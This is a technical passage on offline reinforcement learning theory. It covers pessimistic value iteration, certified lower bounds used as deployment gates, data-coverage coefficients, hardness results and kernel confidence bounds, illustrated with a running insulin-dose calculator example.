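The bound is small if the log has enough records along the best policy's path, even if it has hardly any for other actions. The argument also works with any other policy in place of π*. In the lunch and dinner example, suppose the estimated chances of normal and high blood sugar are exact. The penalties along the path of a policy that always gives the usual dose add up to 0.07 + 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.14, so the learned policy is at most 0.28 worse than that policy. By the same calculation, the learned policy is at most 1.30 worse than one that always gives the larger dose, which is a weak guarantee when no policy can earn more than 2.

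If the usual dose is current practice, the theorem still allows the learned policy to be 0.28 worse than that baseline. Its limit on regret is therefore not enough to decide whether to deploy the policy.

### The penalty for linear models

Counting records for each state and action works only when there are few of them. Jin and colleagues also treat problems in which a known list of d numbers, the feature vector φ(s,a), describes each state and action. They assume that the expected reward and the probability of each next state are both linear in φ. The algorithm then estimates the backup by regularised linear regression, and the penalty is

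Γₕ(s,a) = β √( φ(s,a)ᵀ Λₕ⁻¹ φ(s,a) )

where Λₕ is the sum of φφᵀ over the records at step h, plus the identity matrix. The penalty is large when φ(s,a) points in a direction that few records share. If every state-action pair has a feature of its own, the formula reduces to β/√(N + 1), where N is the number of records of that pair. Kernel versions replace the features with a measure of similarity between inputs.

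With K trajectories, the theorem sets β = c·dH√(log(2dHK/δ)), where c is an unspecified constant. One reason for the factor d is that V̂ₕ₊₁ is estimated from the same log as the regression at step h, so the proof must hold for every value function the algorithm could have produced. Using a separate part of the log for each step removes this dependence and reduces d to √d, apart from logarithmic factors, but leaves each regression with only 1/H of the trajectories.

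### The pessimistic value as a certificate

The number that the algorithm computes for the first step is itself a lower bound on the learned policy's value. The proof works backwards. After the last step, the computed and true values are both zero. Suppose V̂ₕ₊₁ is no higher than the true value of following π̂ from step h + 1, in every state. Then

Q̂ₕ(s,a) ≤ Bₕ(s,a) ≤ E[rₕ + V^π̂ₕ₊₁(sₕ₊₁) | s,a]

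where V^π̂ₕ₊₁ is that true value. The left inequality holds because the penalty is valid, and the right one because V̂ₕ₊₁ is not too high. The expression on the right is the true value of taking action a and then following π̂. Since V̂ₕ(s) is the value of Q̂ₕ for the action that π̂ takes, it cannot be too high either. Repeating the argument back to step 1 shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, V̂₁(s) is a valid lower bound for every starting state at once.

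If the penalties in the lunch and dinner example are valid, the learned policy gives at least 1.30 good meals a day on average. The clinic can average V̂₁ over its patients' starting states and compare the result with the baseline. If it has only a sample of those states, it must subtract a little more for sampling error.

This test needs no held-out data because the penalty's guarantee covers every state, action and step, and therefore holds for any policy the algorithm picks.

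An analyst who wants to use the lower bound to decide whether to deploy a policy needs a penalty with known constants. A theorem that leaves c unspecified shows how the loss shrinks with more data, but doesn't give a value to compare with the baseline. The formula also produces very large penalties. Suppose there are 10 states and 2 actions, each pair has its own feature, so that d = 20, and H = 3 and δ = 0.05. If c were 1, a pair with 1,000 records in a log of 10,000 trajectories would get a penalty of about 7.8, although no return can exceed 3. Reducing that penalty to 0.1 would take more than 8 million records of the pair. An analyst can choose a smaller β that gives better policies in practice, but the theorem then no longer guarantees that the computed value is a lower bound.

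The model class must also be correct. If the true backup is not linear in the features, the regression has an error that more data will not remove. The penalty shrinks as records accumulate and eventually no longer covers this error, so the bound can be wrong even with a very large log. Jiang and Xie warn that it is often not enough for learning or evaluation that the function class contains the true value function. Many proofs need the stronger condition that the class also contains the backup of every function in it. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) notes that sharp and complete guarantees exist only in relatively basic settings.

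Finally, the penalty must be valid at all state-action pairs at once. If each of 1,000 pairs had a 5% chance of an error larger than its penalty, an average of 50 penalties would be too small. The algorithm would then tend to choose the pairs whose values it had overestimated, and spurious correlation would return. An analyst who cannot meet all these conditions can still use the algorithm to find a candidate policy, then test it on held-out trajectories with importance weights.

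A lower bound that holds for every policy at once would let a clinic screen candidate policies however they were found. Chatterjee (2026), in *Bayesian Conservative Policy Optimization (BCPO)*, aims to prove such a bound for problems with finitely many states and actions. The method starts with a prior belief about which state follows each action, which has the same effect as adding imaginary records to the log. It then subtracts one penalty for error in the estimated average reward and another for error in the estimated next-state probabilities. Whenever these penalties are large enough to cover the errors, the pessimistic value is below the true value for every policy.

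The transition penalty should cover the total error in the probabilities of all possible next states. That error can grow with the square root of the number of those states, but Chatterjee absorbs this factor into an unspecified constant. With 36 states, 4 actions and δ = 0.05, the penalty as printed allows for a total error of about 4.2/√n after n records. If all 36 states were equally likely to come next, the average error would be about 4.7/√n. The result therefore supports the form of the bound, but a deployment gate would need the missing factor. A neural-network version without the guarantee scored 200.5 on a pole-balancing task, against 499.7 for imitating the log.

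### Copying current practice where records are few

A large penalty discourages the learned policy from using a rarely recorded action, even if that action works well in current practice. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) proposes keeping such actions at their current rate. If a state-action pair appears in the log fewer than a chosen threshold of N₀ times, the new policy copies the behaviour policy's probability for that pair. It gives all the remaining probability in that state to the action with the highest estimated value among those with at least N₀ records.

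Suppose the current calculator gives the usual dose 70% of the time, a larger one 25% and a much larger one 5%, and the log has only four records of the much larger dose. The new policy still gives the much larger dose 5% of the time, and gives the better of the other two the remaining 95% of the time. If the much larger dose is harmful, it continues to cause harm at the present rate.

The guarantee compares the new policy directly with current practice. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy is worse by no more than

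ζ = (4V_max/(1 − γ)) √( (2/N₀) log(2|S||A|2^|S|/δ) ) − (estimated improvement)

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, V_max is the largest possible return, and γ is the discount factor. A reward t steps ahead is weighted by γᵗ, so 1/(1 − γ) acts as the horizon. If the estimated improvement exceeds the square-root term, ζ is negative and the theorem guarantees a real improvement. For a fixed V_max, the square-root term grows only in proportion to the horizon, while the amount of data required for importance weighting can grow exponentially with it.

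The constants are again very large. With 10 states, 2 actions, a horizon of 3, V_max = 3 and δ = 0.05, the threshold must be about 390,000 records to bring the square-root term down to 0.3. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) used a threshold of 10 in its experiments because it seemed the best compromise. In the small example, that threshold would make the term about 59, although no return exceeds 3. Good results with such a threshold are experimental evidence that copying helps, but the theorem does not explain them.

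Laroche and colleagues also tried a variant that can lower the probability of a rarely recorded action but not raise it. It can drop a good action after a few unlucky records, and it has no safety guarantee. But in their experiments it was even safer than the original, and it performed better in most of them.

Both versions require the behaviour policy's probabilities, which are often unknown when people made the decisions. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2020) estimates those probabilities from the log instead.

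### Whether pessimism is the best rule

Xiao and colleagues, who found that pessimistic, optimistic and best-average rules all have nearly the same worst-case regret, also proved that no rule does nearly as well as possible in every environment. Their proof uses two problems, each with two options. Option 1 is better in the first problem, and option 2 is better by the same amount in the second. A rule that favours option 1 does very well in the first problem and badly in the second, and a rule that favours option 2 does the reverse. Both rules have near-optimal worst-case regret, but no single rule can match the first rule in the first problem and the second rule in the second. As the log grows, the ratio between a rule's regret and the best achievable regret can become arbitrarily large.

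This is consistent with Jin and colleagues' claim that pessimism is minimax optimal, because the two results measure loss differently. Jin and colleagues divide the loss by the uncertainty along the best policy's path, and prove that every algorithm has some problem where the expected ratio is at least a fixed constant. Pessimism matches this limit up to the factor β. After this division, a large loss counts for less when the log contains little information about the best policy, which is also when pessimism does badly.

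Xiao and colleagues offer a similar defence of pessimism. They measure a problem's difficulty by how accurately someone could estimate the best option's value if told which option it was. The pessimistic rule's regret is never more than this difficulty times a factor of order √(log n), where n is the number of records. No such limit holds for the optimistic and best-average rules. They rightly present this as a characterisation of pessimism rather than a proof that it is the best choice. Someone who expects the log to contain few records of the best options has no reason to weight regret by this measure of difficulty.

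Unlike the other two rules, the pessimistic algorithm produces a lower bound on the value of the policy it returns. For deciding whether to deploy that policy, this bound is a stronger argument for pessimism than any of these regret results.

The bound can also be wider than necessary. In an online shop, a customer's next search may not depend on the products shown for the last one. Choosing products is then a series of separate one-step problems, but standard methods still add uncertainty about later steps to the estimate for the current one. Krishnamurthy, Gangwani and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Uncertainty Propagation in Offline RL*, construct intervals that include only as much of this later uncertainty as the problem requires.

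They bound the effect of changing the policy at one step while holding the policy for all later steps fixed. This effect is the change in immediate reward plus the sum of Δ(s′)V(s′) over next states s′, where Δ(s′) is the change in the probability of reaching s′ and V(s′) is the value from s′ onward. If the action does not affect the next state, Δ is zero and uncertainty about V does not matter. Summing the effects over all steps gives the difference in value between the new policy and the behaviour policy, so the method could also provide a gate that tests this difference.

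The weakness is that the analyst does not know Δ. Krishnamurthy and colleagues require an estimate with its own error bound, and that error still widens the interval. Their method therefore helps most when there is enough logged data to establish that actions have little influence on later states. It is a better way to reduce excess caution than shrinking the penalty, because the interval remains valid.

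In *Dynamic Uncertainty Estimation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) adjust the degree of pessimism during training to reduce the gap between target and estimated values. They report better benchmark performance than existing algorithms. A penalty set this way would need a separate proof of validity before the resulting values could serve as certificates.

### Staying close to a reference policy

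Another way to limit risk is to penalize the new policy for moving away from a *reference policy*, usually the one already in use. The penalty is a *temperature* T times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. A higher temperature keeps the new policy closer to the reference. In *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, Liu (2026) studies how much logged data this approach needs when actions have random effects.

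Liu's algorithm is a form of pessimistic value iteration with explicit penalties. For a problem with m state-action pairs, horizon H and N records in total, the simpler penalty for a pair with n records is

Γ = √2·H( ½√(ℓ/n) + ℓ/n ), where ℓ = log(8mHN²/δ)

With 20 pairs, H = 3, δ = 0.05, 10,000 records in total and 1,000 of the pair in question, this penalty is 0.47. Jin and colleagues' linear formula gave 7.8 for a problem of the same size, even with c set to 1. Reducing the penalty to 0.1 takes about 18,500 records of each pair, compared with more than 8 million under the linear formula.

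These explicit constants make a certificate possible. When the penalties are valid, the computed value equals the returned policy's value in the same environment with lower rewards. It is therefore a lower bound on the policy's value after subtracting the KL term, and also on its ordinary value, because removing that term can only raise the total. The bound still requires a finite table of states and actions.

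The KL penalty also reduces the data needed to find a good policy. At temperatures T of at least 1.4H, the number of records needed grows as 1/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors, where ε is the acceptable loss. Without the penalty, it grows as 1/ε². With the penalty, halving the acceptable loss therefore takes about twice as much data rather than four times as much. But at these temperatures the new policy can't differ much from the reference policy. If each action has a deterministic effect, the best policy under the penalty makes no trajectory more than e^(H/T) times as likely as the reference policy does, which is about twice as likely when T = 1.4H.

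At low temperatures, Liu finds a clear advantage for pessimism. When the log comes from the reference policy and contains many rarely tried actions, a method that relies on the plain estimates can lose a constant fraction of the largest possible value, even when the log covers the best policy well. The pessimistic algorithm avoids this loss. By contrast, Xiao and colleagues' worst case includes problems in which the log hardly covers the best option.

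Fine-tuning of language models uses the same KL-regularised objective, with the original model as the reference policy. The reward often comes from a *reward model*, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. Maximising its score favours answers it rates too highly, a form of spurious correlation that researchers call over-optimisation. A pessimistic method would subtract more from the scores of answers unlike those people compared. In Liu's account, Huang and colleagues (2024) argue that the KL penalty alone does not prevent over-optimisation, even when the data cover the best policy. They replace it with a penalty based on the χ² divergence, which rises faster when the new model makes an answer much more likely than the original did. Liu also reports that Wu and colleagues (2025) show that plain estimates can be enough for one-step problems with preference data. However,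 their guarantee includes a factor exponential in the range of rewards divided by the temperature, which is about 22,000 when that ratio is 10. Even a valid lower bound would apply only to the reward reflected in people's comparisons, so it would not cover harms they failed to notice.

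## Proofs about how well the data must cover the policy

A pessimistic learner's loss depends on the penalties along a good policy's path, and these penalties shrink only if the log has enough records of that path. A *coverage coefficient* summarizes this dependence in a single number.

### Measuring coverage

Write d^π(s,a) for the share of policy π's decisions that consist of taking action a in state s, and μ(s,a) for the share of logged records with that state and action. The *concentrability coefficient* of π is the largest ratio between the two:

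C^π = max over s and a of d^π(s,a) / μ(s,a)

The coefficient is 1 if the log matches the policy exactly, and larger otherwise. It is infinite if the policy would ever meet a situation that isn't in the log.

In a problem with one state and one decision, the earlier calculator gives the usual dose 70% of the time, a larger dose 25% and a much larger dose 5%. The coefficient is 1/0.70 ≈ 1.4 for a policy that always gives the usual dose, 4 for always giving the larger dose and 20 for always giving the much larger one. Rashidinejad and colleagues write C* for the coefficient of the best policy. If the larger dose is best, C* is 4, while the *all-policy* coefficient, the maximum over every policy, is 20.

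When a policy makes several decisions in sequence, coverage also depends on which states it reaches. Suppose a new policy would bring patients to dinner with normal blood sugar on 80% of days, compared with 40% now, and the current calculator gives the new policy's dose on half of those normal days. Normal blood sugar followed by that dose then makes up 80% of dinners under the new policy and 20% in the log, a ratio of 4. The analyst does not know the 80% in advance, because it depends on how patients respond. Jiang and Xie point out that C^π is therefore usually unknown, so an error bound that contains it cannot be used directly to decide whether to deploy the policy.

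All-policy coverage is a strong assumption. If every sequence of actions leads to a different state, the all-policy coefficient is at least the number of sequences for any log, which is about a million for two actions and 20 decisions. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (Yin, Wang and Wang, 2025) ranks the usual assumptions from strong to weak. The strongest requires records of every reachable state and action, the next requires a finite all-policy coefficient, and the weakest requires records only of the states and actions that one best policy would reach.

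### How the error depends on coverage

For a single decision with A actions and N records, Chen and colleagues give an explicit version of a bound that Rashidinejad and colleagues first proved. If the noise in each reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1, the pessimistic choice loses at most

4 √( C* ln(4A/δ) / N )

with probability at least 1 − δ, provided N is at least 8C* ln(2/δ). With three doses, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 records, the limit is 0.19 if the larger dose is best and 0.42 if the much larger one is. A coefficient five times as large has the same effect as discarding four-fifths of the log.

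For many-step problems with S states, the number of records needed to come within ε of the best policy is about S·C*/((1 − γ)³ε²), ignoring constants and logarithms. Chen and colleagues also show that no method can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. The learner does not need to know C*.

The error falls faster when the log comes from an expert. For single decisions in S different states, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove an error of order √(S(C* − 1)/N) + S/N. The second term comes from states where the log never shows the best action. With ten states, and again ignoring constants and logarithms, the formula gives:

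| C* | Error with 10,000 records | Error with 40,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (expert only) | 0.001 | 0.0003 |
| 1.1 | 0.011 | 0.005 |
| 4 | 0.056 | 0.028 |
| 20 | 0.139 | 0.069 |

Four times as much data cuts the error to a quarter for an expert log, but only to half for a mixed one. A similar contrast provably holds for many-step problems, where the error is proportional to 1/N when C* is close to 1 and to √(C*/N) when C* is larger.

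With only one state, imitation can do even better. If C* is below 2, the best action makes up more than half of the log, so the learner can choose the most common action. When the best action has a 70% share and the log has 100 records, the expected loss is at most about 0.0002. If C* is above 2, this rule can fail completely, because the most common action may be a poor one. The learner cannot tell which case applies without knowing which action is best, and Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no single setting of the pessimistic penalty is optimal in both cases.

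The fast rates have limited use in deployment. If rewards are non-negative and current practice produced the log, that practice already achieves at least 1/C* of the best possible value. At C* = 1.1 that is 91%, which leaves a new policy little room for improvement.

### What a gate needs and what a learner needs

A deployment gate needs coverage of the policy it tests, while a pessimistic learner needs coverage of some good policy to compete with, not necessarily the best one. In the three-dose example, the log supports a learner that aims to do about as well as always giving the larger dose. It provides much less evidence about always giving the much larger dose, since only one record in 20 is relevant to that policy.

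A log can also contain enough data to learn a policy but not enough to test it. In the earlier problem with 20 decisions, two equally common doses and a state that never changes, the coefficient for always giving the larger dose is 2. A learner that pools records by state can find that policy with a modest log, but a gate based on importance weights would need millions of trajectories to certify it, because it requires trajectories that match the policy at all 20 decisions.

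If the gate tests the difference between two policies, the log must also cover the baseline. It does so automatically when the baseline policy collected the log, but may not when the baseline is, say, a treatment guideline that doctors often ignored.

Poor coverage makes a lower bound looser, but the bound can still be valid. Jiang and Xie describe a method that keeps every candidate value function consistent with the logged data and reports the lowest value that any of them gives the policy. If the true value function is among the candidates, the reported value is very probably no higher than the policy's true value. When coverage is poor, more candidates are consistent with the data and the lowest value drops, so a deployment gate that uses the bound rejects more good policies.

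### Actions that the behaviour policy never took

Importance weighting leaves out the return from any action that the target policy takes but the behaviour policy never does. Suppose that in 30% of cases a new dose calculator gives a dose that the old one never gave, and that its average return in the other 70% is 0.75. The weighted returns then average 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.525, whatever effect the new dose has.

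If the new dose works 90% of the time, the policy's true value is 0.795, well above the baseline of 0.55, but the gate will probably reject the policy no matter how large the log is. If the new dose never works, the true value is 0.525, which is below the baseline, and rejecting the policy is correct. The log would look the same in both cases, so rejection is the only safe decision.

The estimate effectively gives every unsupported action a return of zero, so the lower bound is guaranteed to hold only if returns cannot be negative.

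Self-normalised estimates lack this protection, even with non-negative returns. They divide by the average weight, which is 0.70 here, so they give 0.75 whether or not the new dose works. A gate that uses such an estimate needs a separate check for unsupported actions. An average weight well below 1 in a large log can be a warning sign, although it can also occur because rare large weights have not yet appeared.

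Small gaps in coverage compound over long horizons. If the target policy has a 5% chance of taking an unsupported action at each of 20 decisions, only 36% of its trajectories could appear in the log. The estimate then has an expected value of at most 0.36, even for a perfect policy.

One remedy is to randomize some decisions while collecting the log, as operators of single-decision systems such as recommenders often do. If the calculator picked one of three doses at random 5% of the time, each dose would have a probability of at least 1/60, so no single-decision weight could exceed 60. But some patients would then receive random doses, which may be unacceptable. The alternative is to consider only policies that choose actions already in the log.

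### The same environment, and data collected adaptively

Good coverage does not help if the log comes from a different environment. Pessimistic value iteration requires *compliance*, which means that rewards and next states in the log follow the same probabilities as in deployment, given the state, the action and the earlier records. The coverage coefficient cannot reveal a violation because it compares only how often states and actions occur. A log from patients using a different insulin could have a coefficient of 1 and still be misleading.

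Many proofs assume more than compliance. Chen and colleagues, for example, treat the records as independent draws, but note that the results often extend to a single continuous trajectory. Adaptive collection, in which earlier outcomes influence later actions, can satisfy compliance, but it makes the records dependent.

Suppose a clinic tries a dose that works half the time. It stops if the first try succeeds and otherwise tries once more. The recorded success rate is 100% with probability 1/2, 50% with probability 1/4 and 0% with probability 1/4, so it averages 62.5% instead of 50%. Each try still has the right probability of success, but because the number of tries depends on the results, an ordinary lower bound could be too high.

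The analyst can correct for this by dividing δ among all the possible numbers of tries, or by using a confidence sequence.

Importance weighting must use the action probabilities that applied when each record was collected. Each weighted return then has the correct expected value given the earlier records, and a version of Hoeffding's inequality for such sequences gives the same penalty, provided the number of records is fixed in advance.

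Another problem arises if the recorded state omits something that affects later outcomes. The analyst can treat the patient's whole history as the state, but this removes the advantage of pooling records by state because, as Jiang and Xie note, coverage then depends on the same ratios as importance weighting.

### When good coverage is not enough

If there are too many states to count records for each one, the algorithm has to choose its value estimates from a limited class of functions. The class is *realisable* if it contains the true value function of either the policy under evaluation or the best policy. It is *Bellman complete*, a stronger condition, if it also contains the Bellman backup of every function in it.

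A function class can contain the true value function without containing the backups of its other functions, as a two-state problem shows. The first state always leads to the second, the second always leads back to itself, and there are no rewards. The class consists of functions that give the first state a value of θ and the second 2θ. It contains the true value function, which is zero everywhere. But with a discount factor of 0.9, the backup of any other function in the class gives both states a value of 1.8θ, so the backup is outside the class.

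If the log covers both states equally, a least-squares fit to that backup changes θ to 1.08θ. After 100 rounds of fitting, the error is about 2,200 times its initial size, even with unlimited data. Jiang and Xie credit Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1996) with discovering such failures. They also warn that enlarging the class can destroy completeness, so a more flexible model is not always safer.

*What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) proves a limit that applies to every algorithm, not just the one in that example. The paper assumes that every policy's value function is linear in d known features and that the log covers those features as evenly as possible. Even then, any algorithm needs on the order of (d/2)^H records to estimate a policy's value to within a constant error.

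In the hard instance, each step has m = d/2 ordinary states and one special state, and the log contains only the ordinary ones. The features make the special state's value √m times the value of taking the first action in an ordinary state. That action leads to the next step's special state, so values are multiplied by √m with each step back from the end. At the last step, the reward in an ordinary state is 1 or −1, with a mean of either 0 or m^(−H/2), so the policy's value from the start is 0 or 1, respectively.

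With 20 features and ten steps, the learner has to distinguish an average reward of 0 from one of 0.00001, which takes on the order of ten billion records. All other rewards in the log are zero, so they don't help distinguish the two.

With a million last-step records, the two environments produce almost indistinguishable logs, so a gate that deploys the worthless policy at most 5% of the time can deploy the policy worth 1 only slightly more often. Impossibility results of this kind still allow a valid lower bound, but one too low to be useful.

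Wang and colleagues identify two conditions that restore a guarantee. The first is that the states following the logged ones have features close to those in the log. Their error bound contains a mismatch factor for each step, and these factors multiply, so each must be close to 1 over a long horizon. The second is completeness, which together with even feature coverage reduces the data required to a polynomial in the horizon and the number of features.

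*Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Zanette, 2020) proves that both evaluating and learning policies with linear value functions can require an exponential amount of data. This holds even if each record gives the exact reward and transition probabilities for its state and action, and the log has the best distribution that could be chosen in advance for that class of problems. *Infinite-Horizon Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) constructs a problem with no final step in which no amount of data is enough, even though the features are well covered.

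These linear results leave open whether a small concentrability coefficient would be enough, because the logs in them do not have one. In the instance from Wang and colleagues, the special states never appear in the log, so the coefficient is infinite for a policy that visits them. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) proved that even with an all-policy coefficient of at most 16 and a class of two functions that contains every policy's true value function, the number of records needed still grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states.

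In their hard instance, the agent first chooses between two actions. The first is worth 3/8, where a win is worth 1. The second leads to a random member of a hidden group of intermediate states, from which the agent wins with probability α and otherwise gets nothing. The remaining intermediate states, which no policy can reach, lead to an outcome Z with probability β and otherwise to nothing. Z has a payoff of α/β, which gives all intermediate states the same value, but the log never records that payoff.

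The log samples all the intermediate states evenly, and the learner has to distinguish two cases:

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states in the hidden group | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| α, the value of the second action | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| β | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Wins among records from intermediate states | 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 | 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8 |
| Outcome Z among those records | 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8 | 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8 |
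| Better action | First | Second |

The overall frequencies are identical, so only several records involving the same intermediate state can help. With enough states, the log contains almost no such repeats. Without the unreachable states, the share of wins would give α directly, so the extra coverage causes the difficulty. Foster and colleagues call this *over-coverage*.

The second theorem covers logs collected by real policies, which would not contain unreachable states. For these logs, the number of records must grow either as a power of the number of states or exponentially in the coverage coefficient or the horizon.

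Completeness again removes the barrier, as do deterministic transitions. A stronger coverage condition also removes it by requiring that the probability of moving from any state and action to a next state s′ be at most a constant times the share of s′ in the log. The hard instance violates this condition because Z is missing from the log. Z does not affect the ordinary coefficient because no policy can reach it.

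### The state of the theory in 2025 and 2026

For problems with finitely many states and actions, the theory is nearly complete. Chen and colleagues, in their 2026 monograph, present an optimal rate in C* that applies at every level of accuracy, with no minimum log size. It holds even when the log is too small to estimate all the transition probabilities.

For larger problems, Jiang and Xie's 2025 review describes several sufficient combinations of assumptions. For example, a pessimistic learner can compete with any covered policy if its function class contains the true value function of every candidate policy and is complete for that covered policy. The required search may be computationally infeasible, and the faster alternatives need stronger assumptions.

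*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) aims to avoid both completeness and all-policy coverage. According to Jiang and Xie, it requires coverage of the best policy, one class that contains that policy's value function, and another that contains its ratios d*(s,a)/μ(s,a). But the data it needs grows as 1/ε⁶, where ε is the acceptable loss, so halving ε takes 64 times as much data, compared with four times at a 1/ε² rate.

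Choosing between models remains difficult even when one of two candidate value functions is exactly right, because most standard methods need a further class of functions to identify it. Jiang and Xie describe a method that works without this extra class. It groups the states and actions to which both candidates assign similar values and treats each group as a single unit. The log must then cover the policy's path in this simplified problem, a condition that is hard to interpret.

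Most of these guarantees also assume that the function class is exactly right. Steier lists learning with a misspecified class as an open problem and notes that analysts can rarely check completeness in practice. He suggests fitting value functions and testing whether their one-step errors on held-out data grow with the horizon. Such growth is a warning sign, but its absence does not prove completeness.

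Importance weighting does not assume realisability or completeness, so it is the safer basis for a deployment gate when there are few decisions or the new policy stays close to the old one. For long horizons and larger policy changes, a useful bound usually depends on assumptions about the value functions that cannot be confirmed from the log.

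## Kernel assumptions that set the width of the bound

A *kernel* k(x, x′) is a function that measures how similar two inputs are, which determines how much an observation at one informs predictions at the other. Analysts use kernels to express a vague belief that a value function is smooth in a form they can compute with. Many papers also call the next-state probabilities, P(s′|s,a), a "transition kernel", but these describe the environment rather than the analyst's assumptions. Below, "kernel" always means the similarity kernel.

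### How far one observation reaches

Suppose x is an adjustable setting of the dose calculator and f(x) is the improvement over current practice at that setting. Trials give noisy measurements of f at a few settings, and the clinic wants a lower bound at a setting nobody has tried. A standard choice is the *squared-exponential* kernel,

k(x, x′) = exp( −(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²) )

where the *length-scale* ℓ determines how quickly similarity fades with distance.

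*Gaussian-process regression* starts from a belief about the whole function, in which values at similar inputs are strongly correlated, and updates that belief with the data. The result is a predicted value μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for every input:

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + λ²I)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + λ²I)⁻¹ k(x)

Here y lists the measurements, K contains the similarity between every pair of observed inputs, k(x) lists the similarity between x and each observed input, and λ² is the noise variance the analyst assumes. The formula for σ does not include y, so surprising measurements don't increase σ.

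Take a single measurement of 1 at x = 0, with a noise variance of 0.01. The clinic wants to use the setting x = 0.5 and requires an improvement of at least 0.3. If it subtracts one σ from the prediction, the decision depends on the length-scale:

| | ℓ = 1 | ℓ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of 0 and 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.14 |
| Prediction μ | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| Standard deviation σ | 0.48 | 0.99 |
| Lower bound μ − σ | 0.40 | −0.86 |
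| Gate at 0.3 | Deploy | Reject |

A result of 1 at x = 0 is equally probable under both length-scales, so the measurement is not evidence for one over the other. With more data, analysts usually pick the length-scale that makes the data most probable. The theorems below assume a kernel fixed in advance, so they do not directly cover that practice.

### What the norm rules out

Under the Gaussian belief, a one-σ lower bound is correct with probability 84%, averaged over functions drawn from that belief. A deployment gate requires a guarantee for the one function that describes the patients, and to get it the analyst has to assume a limit on how complicated that function can be.

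Every kernel has a matching set of functions, its *reproducing kernel Hilbert space* (RKHS). The simplest members are weighted sums of kernel "bumps", f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ), and the rest are limits of such sums. The *RKHS norm* ‖f‖ measures a function's size and roughness together. For a sum of bumps,

‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

A single bump of height 1 has a norm of 1. A function that falls from 1 at x = 0 to 0 at x = 0.5 has a norm of at least 2.13 when ℓ = 1 and at least 1.01 when ℓ = 0.25. An analyst who assumes ℓ = 1 and a norm of at most 2 therefore rules out such a fall before seeing any data.

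### The multiplier on σ

The standard guarantee comes from Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error |μ(x) − f(x)| is at most

( B + R√( 2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)) ) ) · σ(x)

for every input x and after every number of observations. The symbols are as follows:

- B is a known upper limit on the norm ‖f‖.
- R limits the noise. The noise must be no more prone to large values than a normal distribution with standard deviation R, which is true of any zero-mean noise between −R and R.
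- γ is the *maximum information gain*, the most that the observations made so far could have revealed about f if someone had chosen their inputs to be as informative as possible. It equals the largest possible value of ½ ln det(I + K/λ²).
- σ(x) is the standard deviation from the formula above, but with λ² set to 1 + 2/T, where T is the planned number of observations. It is therefore larger than the σ in the worked example.

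Kernels that allow rougher functions have a larger γ, because each observation gives less information about the function's values at nearby points, leaving more to learn from further observations. For the squared-exponential kernel with d inputs, γ grows no faster than (ln n)^(d+1) after n observations. For Matérn kernels, which allow rougher functions and have a smoothness parameter ν, γ can grow about as fast as n^(d/(2ν+d)).

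The term γ is there because the bound allows each input to depend on earlier results. If the analyst chose all the inputs without looking at the outcomes, a smaller multiplier is enough. Vakili, Bouziani and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Order Simple Regret for Gaussian Process Bandits*, prove that

L(x) = μ(x) − ( B + (R/λ)√(2 ln(1/δ)) ) · σ(x)

is then a valid lower bound at any one input fixed in advance. The prediction μ(x) is a weighted sum of the measurements, so its error has two parts. One would remain even with noise-free measurements, and it is at most Bσ(x). The other is the same weighted sum applied to the noise. When the inputs are independent of the noise, so are the weights, and a bound of Hoeffding's type applies. When earlier noise influences later inputs, the weights depend on the noise they multiply, and the errors need not cancel.

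With R = λ and δ = 0.05, the noise part of this multiplier is 2.4. Dividing δ among 1,000 candidate settings to cover them all raises it to 4.5. In the sequential bound with the same scaling, the noise part is √(2γ + 2 ln(1/δ)), which is 10.3 when γ is 50.

In the example, with R = 0.1 and B = 2.5, even the smaller multiplier widens the margin from one σ to 4.9σ. This lowers the bound at x = 0.5 from 0.40 to about −1.5, even with the longer length-scale. The gate would then approve only settings within about 0.1 of the one tried if ℓ = 1, and within about 0.02 if ℓ = 0.25.

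A log from a fixed calculator meets the independence condition when each record is a separate decision, but a log of trajectories generally doesn't, even if the behaviour policy never changed. The random part of one transition helps determine the next state, which is also the next input to the regression.

Vakili, Scarlett and Javidi (2021), in *Open Problem*, asked whether sequential data require the wider bound or whether the proofs are loose. Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression*, proved that the wider bound is necessary for some kernels. Their example uses a linear true function and a kernel that is the sum of a linear part and a periodic part. The sampling rule uses the noise in earlier measurements to select each new input so that the estimated slope moves away from the true slope. With probability at least 6/11, the error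 at a point fixed in advance is then at least a constant times (B + (R/λ)√γ)σ.

A multiplier that is valid for every kernel must therefore include √γ. It is still an open question whether a multiplier for only the squared-exponential or Matérn kernels needs it, so an analyst who uses one of these kernels may be using a wider bound than necessary.

### When the length-scale is wrong

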